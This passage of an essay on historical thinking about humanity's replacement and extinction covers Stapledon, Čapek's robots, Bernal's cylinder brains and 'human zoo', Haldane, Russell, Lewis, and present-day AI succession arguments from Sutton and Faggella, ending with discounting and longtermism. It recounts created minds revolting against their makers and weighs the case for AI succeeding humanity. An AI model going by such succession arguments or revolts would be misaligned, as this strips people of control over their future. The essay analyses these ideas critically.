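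In Stapledon's account, the brains carefully design their successors, the Fifth Men, to have every normal emotion but be able to control them all, and to be loyal to the community of all minds. They keep telepathy weak so that nobody merely echoes the group, and limit life to about three thousand years so that the new species won't see itself as life's final achievement. The brains spend centuries on the specifications and then thousands of years on experiments, and at one point fight among themselves about policy.

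Most current proposals for aligning AI also focus on the character of the new mind. The Fifth Men turn out very well, but they still go to war with the brains that made them, because they want to run their own lives and the brains, unable to sympathise with them, try to rule them. The Fifth Men kill the brains, lose a great many of their own people and sink into barbarism. The brains had built safeguards into the Fifth Men but had not guarded against their own wish to stay in charge.

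### Whether the stories are about machines at all

A literary critic might object that this takes the stories too literally. The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, or forced labour, and Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own* stresses that Czechs did not see serfdom as part of the distant past. Bolton mentions a May 1920 book review in which Čapek called machines "slaves of iron" that had replaced human slaves. The robots' manifesto, addressed to the "Robots of the world", obviously parodies the Communist Manifesto. Blackbird (2022), an American literary journal, describes the play as partly about how the profit motive ends humanity.

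Čapek complained when London critics, including George Bernard Shaw and G. K. Chesterton, paid so much attention to the robots. He replied that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots", according to Seton Hill University's *RUR*. The Spectator's 1923 review of *R.U.R.* warned that the play's satire and speculation could make one "mistake it for a play of ideas". Stapledon's great brain is plainly a satire on intellect cut off from feeling, and he may have been thinking more of certain living scholars than of any future ones.

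Čapek's explanation of the play also went beyond labour. "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands," he told the London *Saturday Review*, as Jordan reports in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'*. He said old Rossum stood for nineteenth-century scientific materialism, and young Rossum for the modern scientist who cares only about manufacturing. His remark about the escaped product supports reading the play as a warning about loss of control. It is weaker evidence that the play is about misalignment, because the product could be the whole industry rather than the minds it makes.

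The plot is a better answer to the objection than the interviews are. An allegory about oppressed workers would not need Dr Gall, because employers do not decide whether their workers can feel pain. Real serfs already have wants, but in *R.U.R.* someone has to give the robots theirs, and the characters argue about who did it, why, and whether it caused the revolt. Čapek also took the biology seriously. In a 1936 article that Bolton quotes, he insisted that he had imagined robots made of an organic substance from which life might have evolved by a different path, not tin men full of cogwheels.

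In the preface to *Last and First Men*, Stapledon similarly says he tried to tell a story that seems possible, "or at least not wholly impossible", which is a low standard but one that a pure fable would not need to meet.

The critic is still right about the robots' motives. When Helena asks Radius whether anyone has harmed him, he names no injury and complains that people give orders but can't work, as a revolutionary would complain about an idle upper class. Audiences in 1921 found his hatred believable because they had just watched the Russian Revolution, and the play offers few other reasons why an artificial worker should want to rule. Stapledon's explanation doesn't depend in the same way on his satire of cold-hearted professors. Readers can see without it why a mind that wants only knowledge would eventually want the farmland.

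## The argument for replacing humanity on purpose

Stapledon's great brains kill the people who made them and later design a better species to take over. J. D. Bernal thought people might design their own replacements without any such pressure. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) gave his scheme "about an even chance" of happening. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper notice, called the essay "briskly dogmatic", which is a little unfair, since Bernal offers even odds and admits to disliking some of the changes. He presents the book as a forecast and warns that a forecaster's desires are bad guides. But he also calls risky experiment "the essential quality of life" and seldom sounds sorry about where it leads.

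His argument goes roughly like this.

1. Three enemies hold back the rational mind: the physical world, the body, and people's own desires and confusions.
2. People can overcome the physical world by leaving the Earth, and the body by replacing most of it with machinery.
3. Once everyone has food and comfort, humanity will either settle into a pleasant routine or find a new purpose. The likeliest new purpose is thinking for its own sake.
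4. An unaltered body and brain will eventually limit how far anyone can think.
5. So those who want to go further must alter themselves, and most people won't want to.
6. Humanity therefore divides, and the altered part inherits the future.

### Globes and cylinders

Bernal's space colonies are hollow globes about ten miles across, built from asteroids or material from Saturn's rings. Each runs on sunlight, recycles all its waste and holds perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people, who float about inside. Bernal says that an interior eight miles across would give as much room as a countryside 150 miles square with fifty feet of air above it. The comparison is roughly right, since the volumes are 268 and 213 cubic miles respectively.

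Each globe also reproduces by building a new one against its outer wall and releasing it when it can survive alone. As the globes multiply, they compete for sunlight and for the meteoric matter they grow on, until some colony sets out for another star on a voyage of hundreds or thousands of years. Bernal's main reason for leaving Earth is energy, because the planet catches only about one part in two billion of the sun's output. He also mentions that a civilisation on one planet is vulnerable to geological events.

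In Bernal's account of the body, an eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must give up his body or die. Surgeons keep his brain alive in circulating blood and connect its nerves to instruments. Somebody had already kept a dog's brain alive, which Bernal thought was three-quarters of the way to doing the same for a human. In time the operation becomes the normal end of an ordinary life. People spend 60 to 120 years in their first bodies, dancing, writing poetry and making love, and then go through an unpleasant stage like a chrysalis. They emerge as a brain in a short cylinder, with periscopes, microphones, chemical detectors and jointed arms like a crab's.

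A nerve that can send signals to a machine can also send them to another brain. Bernal expects brains to link by wire or radio, at first to share thoughts and eventually permanently. A single brain might last three hundred or a thousand years, but a compound mind could continue indefinitely, because each member would pass its memories to the group before it died. Synthetic parts would gradually replace living cells. He says the new life would conserve "none of the substance and all the spirit" of the old. This is an early statement of transhumanism, the view that humanity should use technology to go beyond its present biological limits.

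Bernal declares, "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end." This means little as biology, since horseshoe crabs have done well for hundreds of millions of years with much the same body. His argument needs the fourth step, about the limits of the unaltered brain. He recognizes the objection that people could keep their bodies and use better instruments, and replies that a man in a cylinder is still better off than a dead man. That is a good reason to operate on the dying, but not on healthy people, and instruments have improved enormously since 1929 without anyone having to give up their body.

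### The human zoo

Bernal doubts that most people would want this. If psychology taught them to satisfy their ordinary desires, they might live happily and never bother with science again. He points out that more fish stayed in the sea than ever left it. Perhaps a tenth of the population, the scientists and those who think like them, would go on.

He expects governments to depend more and more on scientific advice, until the advisers hold the real power. He doubts that a capitalist state would let a scientific body become rich enough to gain that power, so he looks to a future Soviet state, safe from attack, where scientific institutions would gradually become the government. Everyone else would have harmless occupations and live in "perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". Verso's *Red Scientist* dates the book to the period before and during his conversion to Marxism.

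Russell had feared something like this in *Icarus*. Bernal answers that the arrangement would be unstable only under the present kind of rulers, who would grow inefficient until the clever people they had excluded overthrew them. He thinks scientists could keep power as long as they kept increasing their control over nature. If the majority ever noticed that "something important and terrifying had happened", it would be too late to do anything.

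He admits that the idea of abandoning the rest of mankind would shock the scientists of his day. Whether they invent submarines or depth charges, he says, they feel they are serving humanity. He thinks this loyalty will weaken as they gain money and independence.

Bernal then considers what would happen to the unaltered majority. There might not be room for both kinds, in which case the altered people would have "to reduce the numbers of the others" in self-defence. If the altered people had moved into space by then, they could leave the Earth to the old humanity as a "human zoo", which Bernal says should please both sides. The zoo would be managed so well that its inhabitants would not know that anyone was observing and experimenting on them.

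Bernal's human zoo can please its inhabitants only while they don't know they are in it, and he never suggests asking them. If humanity cannot even find out who governs it, it has suffered an existential catastrophe, however comfortable it is. The cause here is gradual disempowerment, which Bernal offers as a convenient solution even though Forster had already described it as a disaster.

### Who would choose the parents

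Haldane preferred to change people through reproduction. In *Daedalus* he invents an essay by a "rather stupid" undergraduate 150 years in the future, who describes ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb. In the essay, two scientists produce the first such child in 1951, using an ovary from the victim of an aeroplane accident. France officially adopts the method and by 1968 is producing 60,000 children a year. By the undergraduate's time, women give birth to fewer than 30 per cent of British children.

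The main benefit in the story is being able to choose who has children. A laboratory can keep an ovary growing for twenty years and get an egg from it every month, and 90 per cent of the eggs can become children. One woman could therefore have more than 200 children, so a few chosen men and women can be the parents of a whole generation. The undergraduate reports more first-class music and fewer convictions for theft. He believes civilisation would otherwise have collapsed because the "less desirable" had more children. Schiller had the same fear, and the undergraduate's version is no better supported.

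Haldane is vague about who chooses. Each country in the story has its own standard of selection, so the state presumably sets it, and he imagines election posters that promise more musicians, more girls or "a prehensile tail for your great-grandchildren". Voters would decide for people they had judged unfit and for descendants who did not yet exist. It is hard to tell how much of this he wanted. He mocks the eugenic official as a mixture of policeman, priest and procurer, says that his predictions are perhaps "bad dreams", and hopes that family life may survive. He also says that ectogenesis would be intolerable under existing relations between the classes and the sexes. In *Heredity and Politics* (1938) he argued against compulsory sterilisation.

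Haldane described the complete replacement of humanity in "The Last Judgment", an essay in *Possible Worlds and Other Essays* (1927). It is set tens of millions of years from now, when the moon is about to destroy the Earth. Most people are happy and do nothing. A minority breeds a new kind of human that can live on Venus, with an extra sense that keeps each individual under the influence of the community, and the old species dies with the Earth. Haldane's replacement is easier to defend than Bernal's scheme because everyone on Earth would have died anyway.

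Bernal expects less from eugenics. He thinks it could produce beautiful and healthy people but could not take them beyond the limits of the flesh, and he gives no rule about who may have children. Yet he assumes that authority will eventually control "the quantity and quality of population", and in his account scientists hold that authority by then, whereas Haldane at least pictures an election. Bernal describes the people who stay behind as "too stupid or too stubborn to change".

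### Russell on rule by experts

In *The Scientific Outlook*, Russell (1931) imagines life in a state run by scientific experts, possibly with Bernal in mind. In his account, experts gain power under socialism as much as under capitalism, because voters cannot judge technical questions such as currency and credit. He assumes the experts will be honest and industrious, but he expects them to interfere in people's lives, because anyone restrained enough to leave people alone would never have reached the top.

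The experts would breed two kinds of people. *The Scientific Outlook* suggests that about 25 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men would become parents, and the state would sterilise everyone else. Each chosen woman would have eight or nine children, about enough to keep the population steady. Rulers would breed their successors for brains and strength of character, and workers for patience and muscle, until the two groups were "almost different species". A worker's child who proved as clever as the rulers could join them if he gave up his old friends. If he refused, the rulers would reluctantly send him to "the lethal chamber".

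So far this differs from Bernal's future mostly in tone. Russell's more important prediction is about the rulers, who distrust love and friendship as distractions from duty and grow harsh. Elderly heads of department punish young researchers who question the fundamentals, so respect for authority eventually puts an end to discovery. Bernal's state could not survive this, because by his own account it must keep increasing its power over nature or relapse into "a perfectly ordinary aristocracy". Soviet history partly supports Russell. In 1948 Stalin's government suppressed Mendelian genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's theories, though Soviet physics flourished in the same years.

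Russell also expected the rulers to become sadists who would experiment on people, but his psychological argument is weak, since many monks and nuns have given up family life without becoming sadists. He thought the system would end in bloodshed or "the rediscovery of joy", then conceded that drugs might make people put up with anything.

### Lewis and the Conditioners

C. S. Lewis, who taught English literature at Oxford, made an objection that applies even if the rulers are kind. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argues that "Man's conquest of Nature" is really power that some people hold over others, with nature as the instrument. The owners of an aeroplane can refuse to carry other people, or can bomb them. Contraception gives living people power over those who might be born.

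Power over human nature would work the same way between generations. If one generation learned how to give its descendants any character it liked, the descendants would have better machines, but the planners would already have determined how those machines were used. Lewis calls the planners Conditioners, and expects a few hundred of them to rule billions of people, most of them not yet born. This is a good reply to Haldane's election posters, because the great-grandchildren who would be given tails cannot vote on the matter.

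Bernal's partial answer is that people change as they get what they want, and then want something new, so no generation's desires are final. This answer holds only if each generation also inherits the power to redesign itself, and nobody in the human zoo has that power.

Lewis's next claim is more doubtful. He says earlier teachers passed on a shared moral tradition, which he calls the Tao, that also bound them. The Conditioners decide what kind of conscience their descendants will have, so they cannot appeal to conscience to make that choice. He concludes that only their impulses can guide them, and since nature produced those impulses, nature has conquered man after all. But a mother who learns that hormones contribute to her love for her baby doesn't usually stop loving it. Lewis also allows people inside the tradition to use one part of it to correct another. The Conditioners could do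 that too, unless, as he supposes, they had already rejected all of it.

Bernal's scientists still value the pursuit of knowledge, but they drop other traditional values that get in its way. Lewis's better argument against this is that planners who sacrifice living people for posterity rely on a duty to their descendants, which comes from the same tradition that tells them to be just to their neighbours. They need a reason for keeping one duty and not the other.

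### The quarrel between Haldane and Lewis

Lewis also put these worries into fiction. He said that Stapledon's *Last and First Men* and an essay in Haldane's *Possible Worlds* had provoked him to write *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), in which a physicist called Weston wants to colonise Mars. In *That Hideous Strength* (1945), a scientific institute keeps a severed head alive with blood, much as Bernal had imagined surgeons doing.

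Haldane (1946) responded to Lewis's novels rather than his lectures in *Auld Hornie, F.R.S.*, a title that makes the Devil a Fellow of the Royal Society. He praised the storytelling and attacked nearly everything else. He said that very few notable scientists outside Germany and Italy had become Fascists, compared with a much larger share of clergymen, lawyers and writers. He would be happy if human babies had as good a chance of growing up as the mosquito larvae in his laboratory, and he thought Lewis was making that harder to achieve. He also couldn't see why a severed head should live longer than a whole person, a question that could fairly be put to Bernal too.

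Haldane's best argument comes from arithmetic. Lewis had written that one can correct a wrong sum only by going back to the mistake. Haldane replied that he often solved equations by iteration, which means making a guess, using a formula to turn it into a better guess, and repeating. Starting from 0.06, he solved 7009X³ − 7470X² − 7801X + 516 = 0 this way and got 0.06261. Later rounds of the calculation correct small mistakes, and he thought solving a moral problem was much the same.

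The method works here because the first guess is close enough that each round cuts the error to about a ninth. If Haldane had started from 2, the same formula would have given 3.4, then 25, and then ever larger numbers. Iteration is a good model for gradual reform, in which people can see a mistake and still want to correct it, but a bad one for redesigning the people who would have to notice the mistake.

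Haldane's second attack on Lewis, published in 1948 and reprinted in *A Scientist Strikes Back*, came closer to the problem of the Conditioners. Lewis had argued that calling one morality better than another assumes an absolute standard. Haldane answered that anyone can see that one man is taller than another without a standard of tallness. He also argued that someone who finds a man bleeding by the roadside should have learned a little more first aid, and that imagining a perfect rescuer doesn't help. On this view, the Conditioners could improve people little by little without a final theory of the good. But people already agree on what "taller" means, whereas the Conditioners would be deciding what "better" will mean.

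Lewis wrote a rejoinder to the first attack but did not publish it. It first appeared in 1966, after both men had died, and the manuscript lacks its last page or two. Lewis wrote that his target was scientism, not science. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *A Sarcasta-Review of the Ransom Trilogy by J.B.S. Haldane* (2015) discusses the passage where he defined scientism as the belief that the survival of our species is the supreme moral end, even if the species must lose everything that makes it valuable in order to survive. He also denied thinking that all planning leads to hell. He thought that under modern conditions any effective invitation to hell would look like scientific planning, as Hitler's had.

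Lewis's political argument is simpler: he was a democrat because he thought nobody "good enough to be trusted with uncontrolled power over others" (reprinted in *C. S. Lewis Daily*, 2013). He would rather be ruled by a robber baron than an inquisitor, since the baron might at some point have enough, while the inquisitor torments people with the approval of his own conscience.

Haldane and Lewis agreed on this more than either noticed. Haldane wanted a society in which every man and woman had the leisure and education to help manage it, which rules out government by Bernal's tenth as firmly as Lewis's distrust does. But Lewis was the better judge of uncontrolled power. Haldane ended his review by praising the Soviet Union for casting out Mammon, three years after the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov had died in one of its prisons.

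### AI as a successor

Some people now make a similar case for artificial intelligence. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, did so in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025. He argued that humanity has no common government or agreed view of how to run the world, that researchers will figure out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power over time. He concluded that digital minds or augmented humans will inevitably succeed present humanity, and suggested that people could choose to regard them as offspring and be proud of them.

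The claim about power is doubtful as a general rule, since brilliant physicists often work for less brilliant politicians. Even if all of Sutton's premises are true, they give no reason for pride in being replaced. People expect to die and still reasonably try to put it off, and humanity could treat its replacement the same way.

Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, requires more of a successor. By a "worthy successor" he means a mind so capable and so morally valuable that one would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new powers. He doesn't think anyone knows how to build such a mind yet, and he opposes the current race between AI companies.

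Lewis's question about who chooses applies to both men. If developers can't control an AI successor's values, nobody will have chosen the character of everything that follows. If they can give it whatever values they like, a few hundred people at a handful of companies could make that choice, the same number Lewis gave for his Conditioners.

Bernal might not have supported AI succession. He expected people to make artificial life but keep it as a servant, "not allowed to evolve freely except for experimental purposes". The successors he imagined start out as human patients, and he wrote that replacing a brain cell with a synthetic part "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness".

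Bernal's case for the individual depends on this continuity. The physiologist with the broken neck accepts the operation because he expects to wake up afterwards. If the surgeons planned instead to let him die and switch on a cleverer machine, he might be pleased for science, but he would have no reason of his own to agree. For the species, Bernal wants knowledge to grow and life to keep experimenting. A machine with no human past might do both, so this part of his argument also applies to AI.

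Most people in Bernal's future have no continuity with their successors either, because nine-tenths of them never enter a cylinder and no compound mind keeps their memories. The altered tenth would be nearly as foreign to them as an AI system, and possibly as dangerous.

An AI successor descended from language models would inherit human languages, mathematics and stories, because developers train those models on a vast amount of human writing. Children also inherit a culture without inheriting their parents' memories, and few parents mind that their children will outlive them. But children almost always share their parents' capacity for pleasure, pain and affection. A machine might lack that capacity, even if it could repeat everything people have written about love.

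Faggella requires consciousness in order to exclude such a machine, but there is no generally accepted test for consciousness. Bernal does not require it. In his book, humanity's last descendants are masses of atoms in space that communicate by radiation, and he accepts that consciousness may have vanished by then. His only comment is that this "may be an end or a beginning".

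## Why the end of humanity would matter

Bernal could calmly imagine a future without consciousness because he cared most about life continuing to experiment. Anyone who wants humanity itself to last needs a different account of what would be lost if it ended. The loss depends partly on how long humanity could otherwise survive. Between 1887 and 1929, the best-known scientific estimates of that time rose from about five million years to a trillion years.

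### How the future became long

In the 1840s, physicists accepted that energy cannot come from nothing, so they had to ask what the Sun was using up. Ordinary burning would not last nearly long enough. In 1854 the Scottish physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that meteors kept the Sun hot by falling into it, and estimated that it would last about 300,000 more years. Kragh (2016), in *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910*, calls this the first attempt to calculate the end of the Sun's life from physical theory.

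There were far too few meteors to fuel the Sun, so physicists turned to Hermann von Helmholtz's idea that the Sun gives out heat as it shrinks under its own gravity. In 1871 he estimated that it would last another 17 million years. Thomson was more pessimistic in a lecture of 1887, reprinted as *Kelvin on the sun*. He calculated that the Sun's surface must be sinking by 35 metres a year. By the time its radius had halved, it would have given out 20 million years' worth of heat, but would be about as dense as lead and probably unable to shrink much further. New measurements had shown that the Sun was losing heat 1.7 times as fast as he had assumed, which shortened all his figures. He thought it rash to count on more than "five or six million years of sunlight for time to come".

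The prospect of human extinction upset people who believed in progress. Charles Darwin expected humans to become far more perfect, and found it intolerable to think that they would then die out. In 1893, an Irish astronomer announced that the Sun had already spent about four-fifths of its energy, as Moynihan (2021) reports in *Creatures of the dawn*.

In March 1903 researchers in Paris reported that radium gives off about 100 calories per gram every hour, enough to heat its own weight of water from freezing to boiling. The physicist Ernest Rutherford calculated that 2.5 parts of radium per million would account for all the Sun's heat. The astronomer George Darwin suggested multiplying the old estimates of the Sun's total supply of heat by ten or twenty. H. G. Wells had told an audience in 1902 that the Earth would end up dead and frozen. When he reprinted the lecture in 1913, he added a footnote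 saying that radioactivity had changed all this.

The Sun's energy does come from atoms, but not from radium. Astronomers could not find radium in the Sun's light, and Kragh says they had effectively given up the radium theory by 1915. The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin had suspected an atomic source in 1899, when he objected to Thomson's figures because nobody knew what energies atoms contained, or whether conditions at the centre of the Sun might release them.

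The largest estimate came from the British physicist James Jeans. In *The Universe Around Us* (1929), he expected the Earth to stay habitable for about a million million years. By then it would be 10 per cent further from a dimmer Sun and about 30°C colder. He imagined a penny on top of Cleopatra's Needle, the obelisk in London, with a postage stamp on the penny. The obelisk's height represents the age of the Earth, the thickness of the penny and stamp together represents the time people have existed, and the thickness of the stamp represents the time they have been civilised. On this scale, the future would be a pile of stamps higher than Mont Blanc.

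Jeans's estimate was too high because he thought that stars could turn whole atoms into radiation. The Sun fuses hydrogen into helium, which releases less than 1 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. It has about five thousand million years left, though Moynihan notes that many scientists now give complex life on Earth less than one thousand million. Even five hundred million years would be about a hundred times Thomson's figure.

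Jeans also considered accidents. About six stars in our galaxy flare up as novae each year, so if every star ran the same risk, the Sun would become a nova about twenty times in a million million years, and once would be enough to kill everyone. He admitted that nobody knew whether the Sun was at risk. We now know it isn't, because a nova needs two stars close together. All the accidents he listed were astronomical, although Russell and Churchill had already described more urgent ones. He still concluded that astronomy offers a message of hope for the race and "responsibility to the individual", because people now are laying the foundations of a very long future.

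Chamberlin had been thinking about that responsibility for decades. By 1903, according to Moynihan, Chamberlin was arguing that the best actions are those whose effects build up over long ages. The same reasoning makes lasting damage worse, so he urged care with the Earth's finite resources. He had also proposed that carbon dioxide warms the climate, and he wanted people to consider generations tens of thousands of years away. In 1910 he said that the highest altruism he could imagine was to start things that would still do good "ages after they have lost the name" of whoever started them.

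However, a long future makes an action more valuable only if its effects last. People ten thousand years ago domesticated wheat and goats, and we still benefit, but it is hard to name much else they did whose effects we can still trace. Preventing extinction is unusual because its effect lasts as long as humanity does.

### Russell's free man

Russell published "A Free Man's Worship" in December 1903, nine months after the news about radium. It opens with a fable in which God grows bored with the praises of the angels and creates a world of suffering creatures to amuse himself. When man has learned to worship him and renounce pleasure, God smiles and sends another sun crashing into man's sun. He thinks it was a good play and decides to have it performed again.

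Russell says the world science describes is even more purposeless than this. Everything people have achieved must perish in "the vast death of the solar system", and they can build their lives safely only on "unyielding despair". But he argues that nature's power to crush people is no reason to admire it, and that they remain free to judge the universe by their own ideals. He thinks they should stop demanding happiness for themselves, contemplate what is good and beautiful, and be kind to each other because they share the same doom.

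Russell's free man has to live without the consolation of a final judgement, which older accounts of the end offered. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, Moynihan distinguishes an apocalypse, in which God sorts the good from the bad and completes the moral order, from extinction, which leaves that order unfinished while the physical world carries on.

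Russell's ethical advice is better than his reason for despair. If an achievement must last for ever to be worth anything, a civilisation that lasts a million million years is as worthless as one that lasts a week. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made the related point in 1971 that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that is true in a million years matters now.

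Russell came to worry less. In his 1927 lecture *Why I Am Not a Christian*, he said that nobody is really made miserable by what will happen millions of years from now, and that the thought "merely makes you turn your attention to other things". He doesn't propose delaying the end in either the essay or the lecture, which was reasonable because he was writing about the death of the Sun. In *Icarus*, where the danger comes from people, he does look for ways to prevent it.

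### Whether later lives count for less

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already explained why a distant end might matter. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he argued for temporal impartiality, the view that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". As a utilitarian, he wanted the greatest total happiness, and he thought the interests of posterity should count as much as those of the living. In the same book, which he kept revising until his death in 1900, he says that everyone refusing to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". This assumes that most lives contain more happiness than misery, and if they don't, his reasoning implies that a longer future would be worse.

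He allowed only one reason to give future people less weight, which is that our effects on them are less certain and they may not exist at all.

Economists often apply a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for 1/1.01^1000, or about 1/21,000, of its full value. Saving one life today would then count as much as saving 21,000 lives 1,000 years from now. With no discount, saving the 21,000 would count 21,000 times as much as saving the one.

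At the same rate, most of Jeans's future has almost no value. A steady benefit that continues for ever is worth 100 times one year's benefit, and everything after the first thousand years adds less than two days' worth. Someone who discounts at 1 per cent would therefore put practically the same value on the future whether the Sun had five million years left or a million million.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, took both sides of this question within four years. On 28 February 1925, aged 22, he gave a talk to the Apostles, a private discussion society to which Sidgwick had also belonged. He said he saw the world in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits, and treated time the same way. He said the world would cool and everything would die, but that this was a long way off and "its present value at compound interest is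 almost nothing" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*). He added that a blank future does not make the present less valuable.

In "A Mathematical Theory of Saving" (1928), he called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments, and blamed the practice on weakness of imagination. The paper asks how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey supposes that wealth can raise enjoyment only up to some maximum, which he calls Bliss. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave him a way to explain the answer without calculus. Suppose the nation saves £x a year and then decides to spend £1 more. It falls behind by 1/x of a year, so it spends that much longer at its present level of enjoyment, U, and that much less time at Bliss, B. The extra pound brings a pleasure u. At the right rate of saving, the gain and the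 loss are equal:

> u = (B − U)/x, or x × u = B − U

By Ramsey's rule, the rate of saving, multiplied by the pleasure that one more pound would bring, should equal the shortfall from Bliss. Using a rough guess about how enjoyment rises with income, he found that a family with £500 a year should save about £300. He accepted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. Later economic models usually include a discount rate anyway, and INET's *Janeway on Ramsey and Keynes* notes that a model may have no solution without a high enough one. That is a practical reason to use a discount rate, but it doesn't show that later people's enjoyment is worth less.

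Ramsey's two remarks contradict each other if both are claims about value. The best way to reconcile them is to read the first as a remark about feelings. Earlier in his talk, he discussed Russell's lecture "What I Believe" and said he would call his own outlook "What I feel". He thought the facts about the universe could not make it right or wrong to be depressed, and that it was pleasanter and more useful not to be. Nobody could stop the Earth from cooling, but a government could decide to save more. A person can consistently refuse to brood over the cooling and still give future generations full weight when deciding how much to save.

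On that reading, Ramsey recommended in 1925 a picture in which distant things look small, which is a good example of the weak imagination he complained about in 1928. He may have changed his mind. In any case, his earlier attitude doesn't help with an extinction that people could prevent. His later principle implies that the enjoyment lost in such an extinction should count in full, but the 1928 paper never considers the case. It assumes that the nation lasts for ever and that no disaster will sweep away its savings in the near future.

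### The people, the species or the values

Haldane's "The Last Judgment" is a good test of what exactly would be lost if humanity ended. The story is written as a broadcast to the children of a colony on Venus, explaining how the Earth ended when the moon fell. People on Earth had learned to get power from the tides, which slows the Earth's rotation and eventually brings the moon back towards it. Without tide machines, the day would have taken more than 50 billion years to become as long as the month, but with them it did so before the year 18 million.

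By the year five million these people live for about three thousand years each, have almost abolished pain, and devote themselves to love, music and flowers. When they learn that the moon will fall, most of them regard the death of their species "with less aversion than their own" and take no effective action. Someone who discounted future harms at 1 per cent a year could not object to this inaction, because the disaster would have counted for almost nothing until the last few centuries before it happened.

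The people who colonised Venus were very different. Their ancestors adapted to thin air over ten thousand years of selection, and to heat over a much longer time. They overcame pride, preferences about whom to mate with, and eventually pity. They killed everything that lived on Venus. When the last ship from Earth arrived, its crew could no longer have children with the colonists, who used the crew for experiments.

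If individual people are what matters, the worst thing in the story is the death of everyone on Earth, and the colony does nothing to make up for it. This view also makes it hard to say who loses if humanity ends without anyone being killed, for example because people stop having children. If the species is what matters, that is lost too, because the colonists cannot breed with humans. If values are what matters, the answer depends on whose. The people who died would have recognised little of themselves in the colonists, who have no pity. In the terminology used for AI, the colonists' victory could be an existential catastrophe even though humanity's descendants survive and have a great future.

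The broadcaster sees little to regret, "since happiness does not summate". He says that ten million people's happiness is not a million times the happiness of ten, and that the old species would have achieved no more in a thousand million years than it did in 39 million. Sidgwick would have disagreed. Earlier in the story the population settles at about twelve thousand million. Over another 961 million years, a population of that size would have had more than 10^19 years of happy life in total.

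The broadcaster's claim that happiness cannot be added together is hard to accept, because it should apply to suffering as well. It would then be unclear why an epidemic that leaves ten million people in agony should be much worse than one that does the same to ten. He is more convincing about achievement, because a civilisation that has stopped discovering anything does not make up for it by lasting longer.

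Haldane says in his epilogue that his ideal lies somewhere between the two societies. But he also writes that humanity will escape its end only by showing that the individual is negligible compared with humanity's destiny, which is close to what the children on Venus are told.

Stapledon tried to value humanity as a whole without despising individual lives. In the preface to *Last and First Men*, he says that stories of the far future should "mould our hearts to entertain new values". His Fifth Men teach themselves to admire, even in bereavement, "not persons, but that great music of innumerable personal lives" (Stapledon uses the image of music throughout the book). They turn down immortality because they think it would ruin them spiritually, and settle for living fifty thousand years. At the end of the novel, when the last human species faces certain death, one of its members says, "It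 is very good to have been man."

If humanity is like music, its end need not be a disaster. A symphony does not become twice as good by lasting twice as long, but it suffers badly if the orchestra stops in the second movement. This fits a common intuition that it would be worse for humanity to die out now, with so much unfinished, than after a full history of a thousand million years. It also explains why Stapledon's last people can be calm about extinction while his contemporaries should not be. The comparison is dangerous when applied to suffering, because a harsh chord can improve a piece of music, but a person in agony gains nothing from improving the story of the human race, and there may be no audience that benefits either.

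### From Sidgwick to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill bases it on three claims: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives go better. Sidgwick had argued for the first, Jeans had given figures for the second, and Chamberlin believed the third. Russell and Churchill had added that humanity might soon destroy itself. So the main premises were all in print by 1930, mostly in different books.

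The British philosopher Derek Parfit drew on Sidgwick in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most readers to think the opposite. His reason was that after the first war, humanity might still have a billion years ahead of it. He cited Sidgwick's view that destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. Parfit noted that people who care little for sums of happiness could agree if they value science, the arts and moral progress, a position closer to Stapledon's.

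By 1930, nobody had calculated the value of making extinction slightly less likely. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. About two thousand million people were alive in 1930. If the population had stayed at that level for Jeans's million million years, and each person had lived 60 years, there would have been about 3 × 10^19 future lives. Reducing the chance of early extinction by one in a thousand million would then have saved, on average, more than 30 thousand million lives, over fifteen times the world's population. Nick Bostrom published a similar calculation in 2013. Assuming at least 10^16 future lives, he concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

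A method for making decisions under uncertainty was already available. Ramsey helped to found its modern theory in "Truth and Probability", a 1926 essay that measures how strongly people believe something by the bets they would accept. He also held that later enjoyments should count as much as earlier ones, and Jeans gave an estimate of the length of the future shortly before Ramsey died in January 1930. But Ramsey's paper on saving leaves out disasters, and Jeans considered only accidents that nobody could have prevented at the time.

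Many people distrust the result of such calculations, which is that reducing the probability of extinction by one in a billion, a change far too small to measure, outweighs saving everyone alive. If a theory lets a tiny chance of a huge benefit override any certain good, anyone who promises a large enough future can use it to justify almost anything.

The American philosopher David Thorstad has raised a different problem, which takes up Sidgwick's exception about uncertainty. Suppose the risk of extinction is 1 per cent every year from now on. Humanity would then survive for another 99 years on average, and removing this year's risk completely would add only one year. But if all later years were safe until Jeans's million million years were up, removing this year's risk would add ten thousand million years on average. Longtermists who think the present risk is high therefore also need to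 believe that it will become very low and stay low.

Russell expected a single world government to provide that safety, but also expected it to be tyrannical. Haldane's colonists plan to spread to Jupiter and then to the stars, so that no single disaster can reach them all. Distance protects them from falling moons, but less reliably from an enemy that can also travel.

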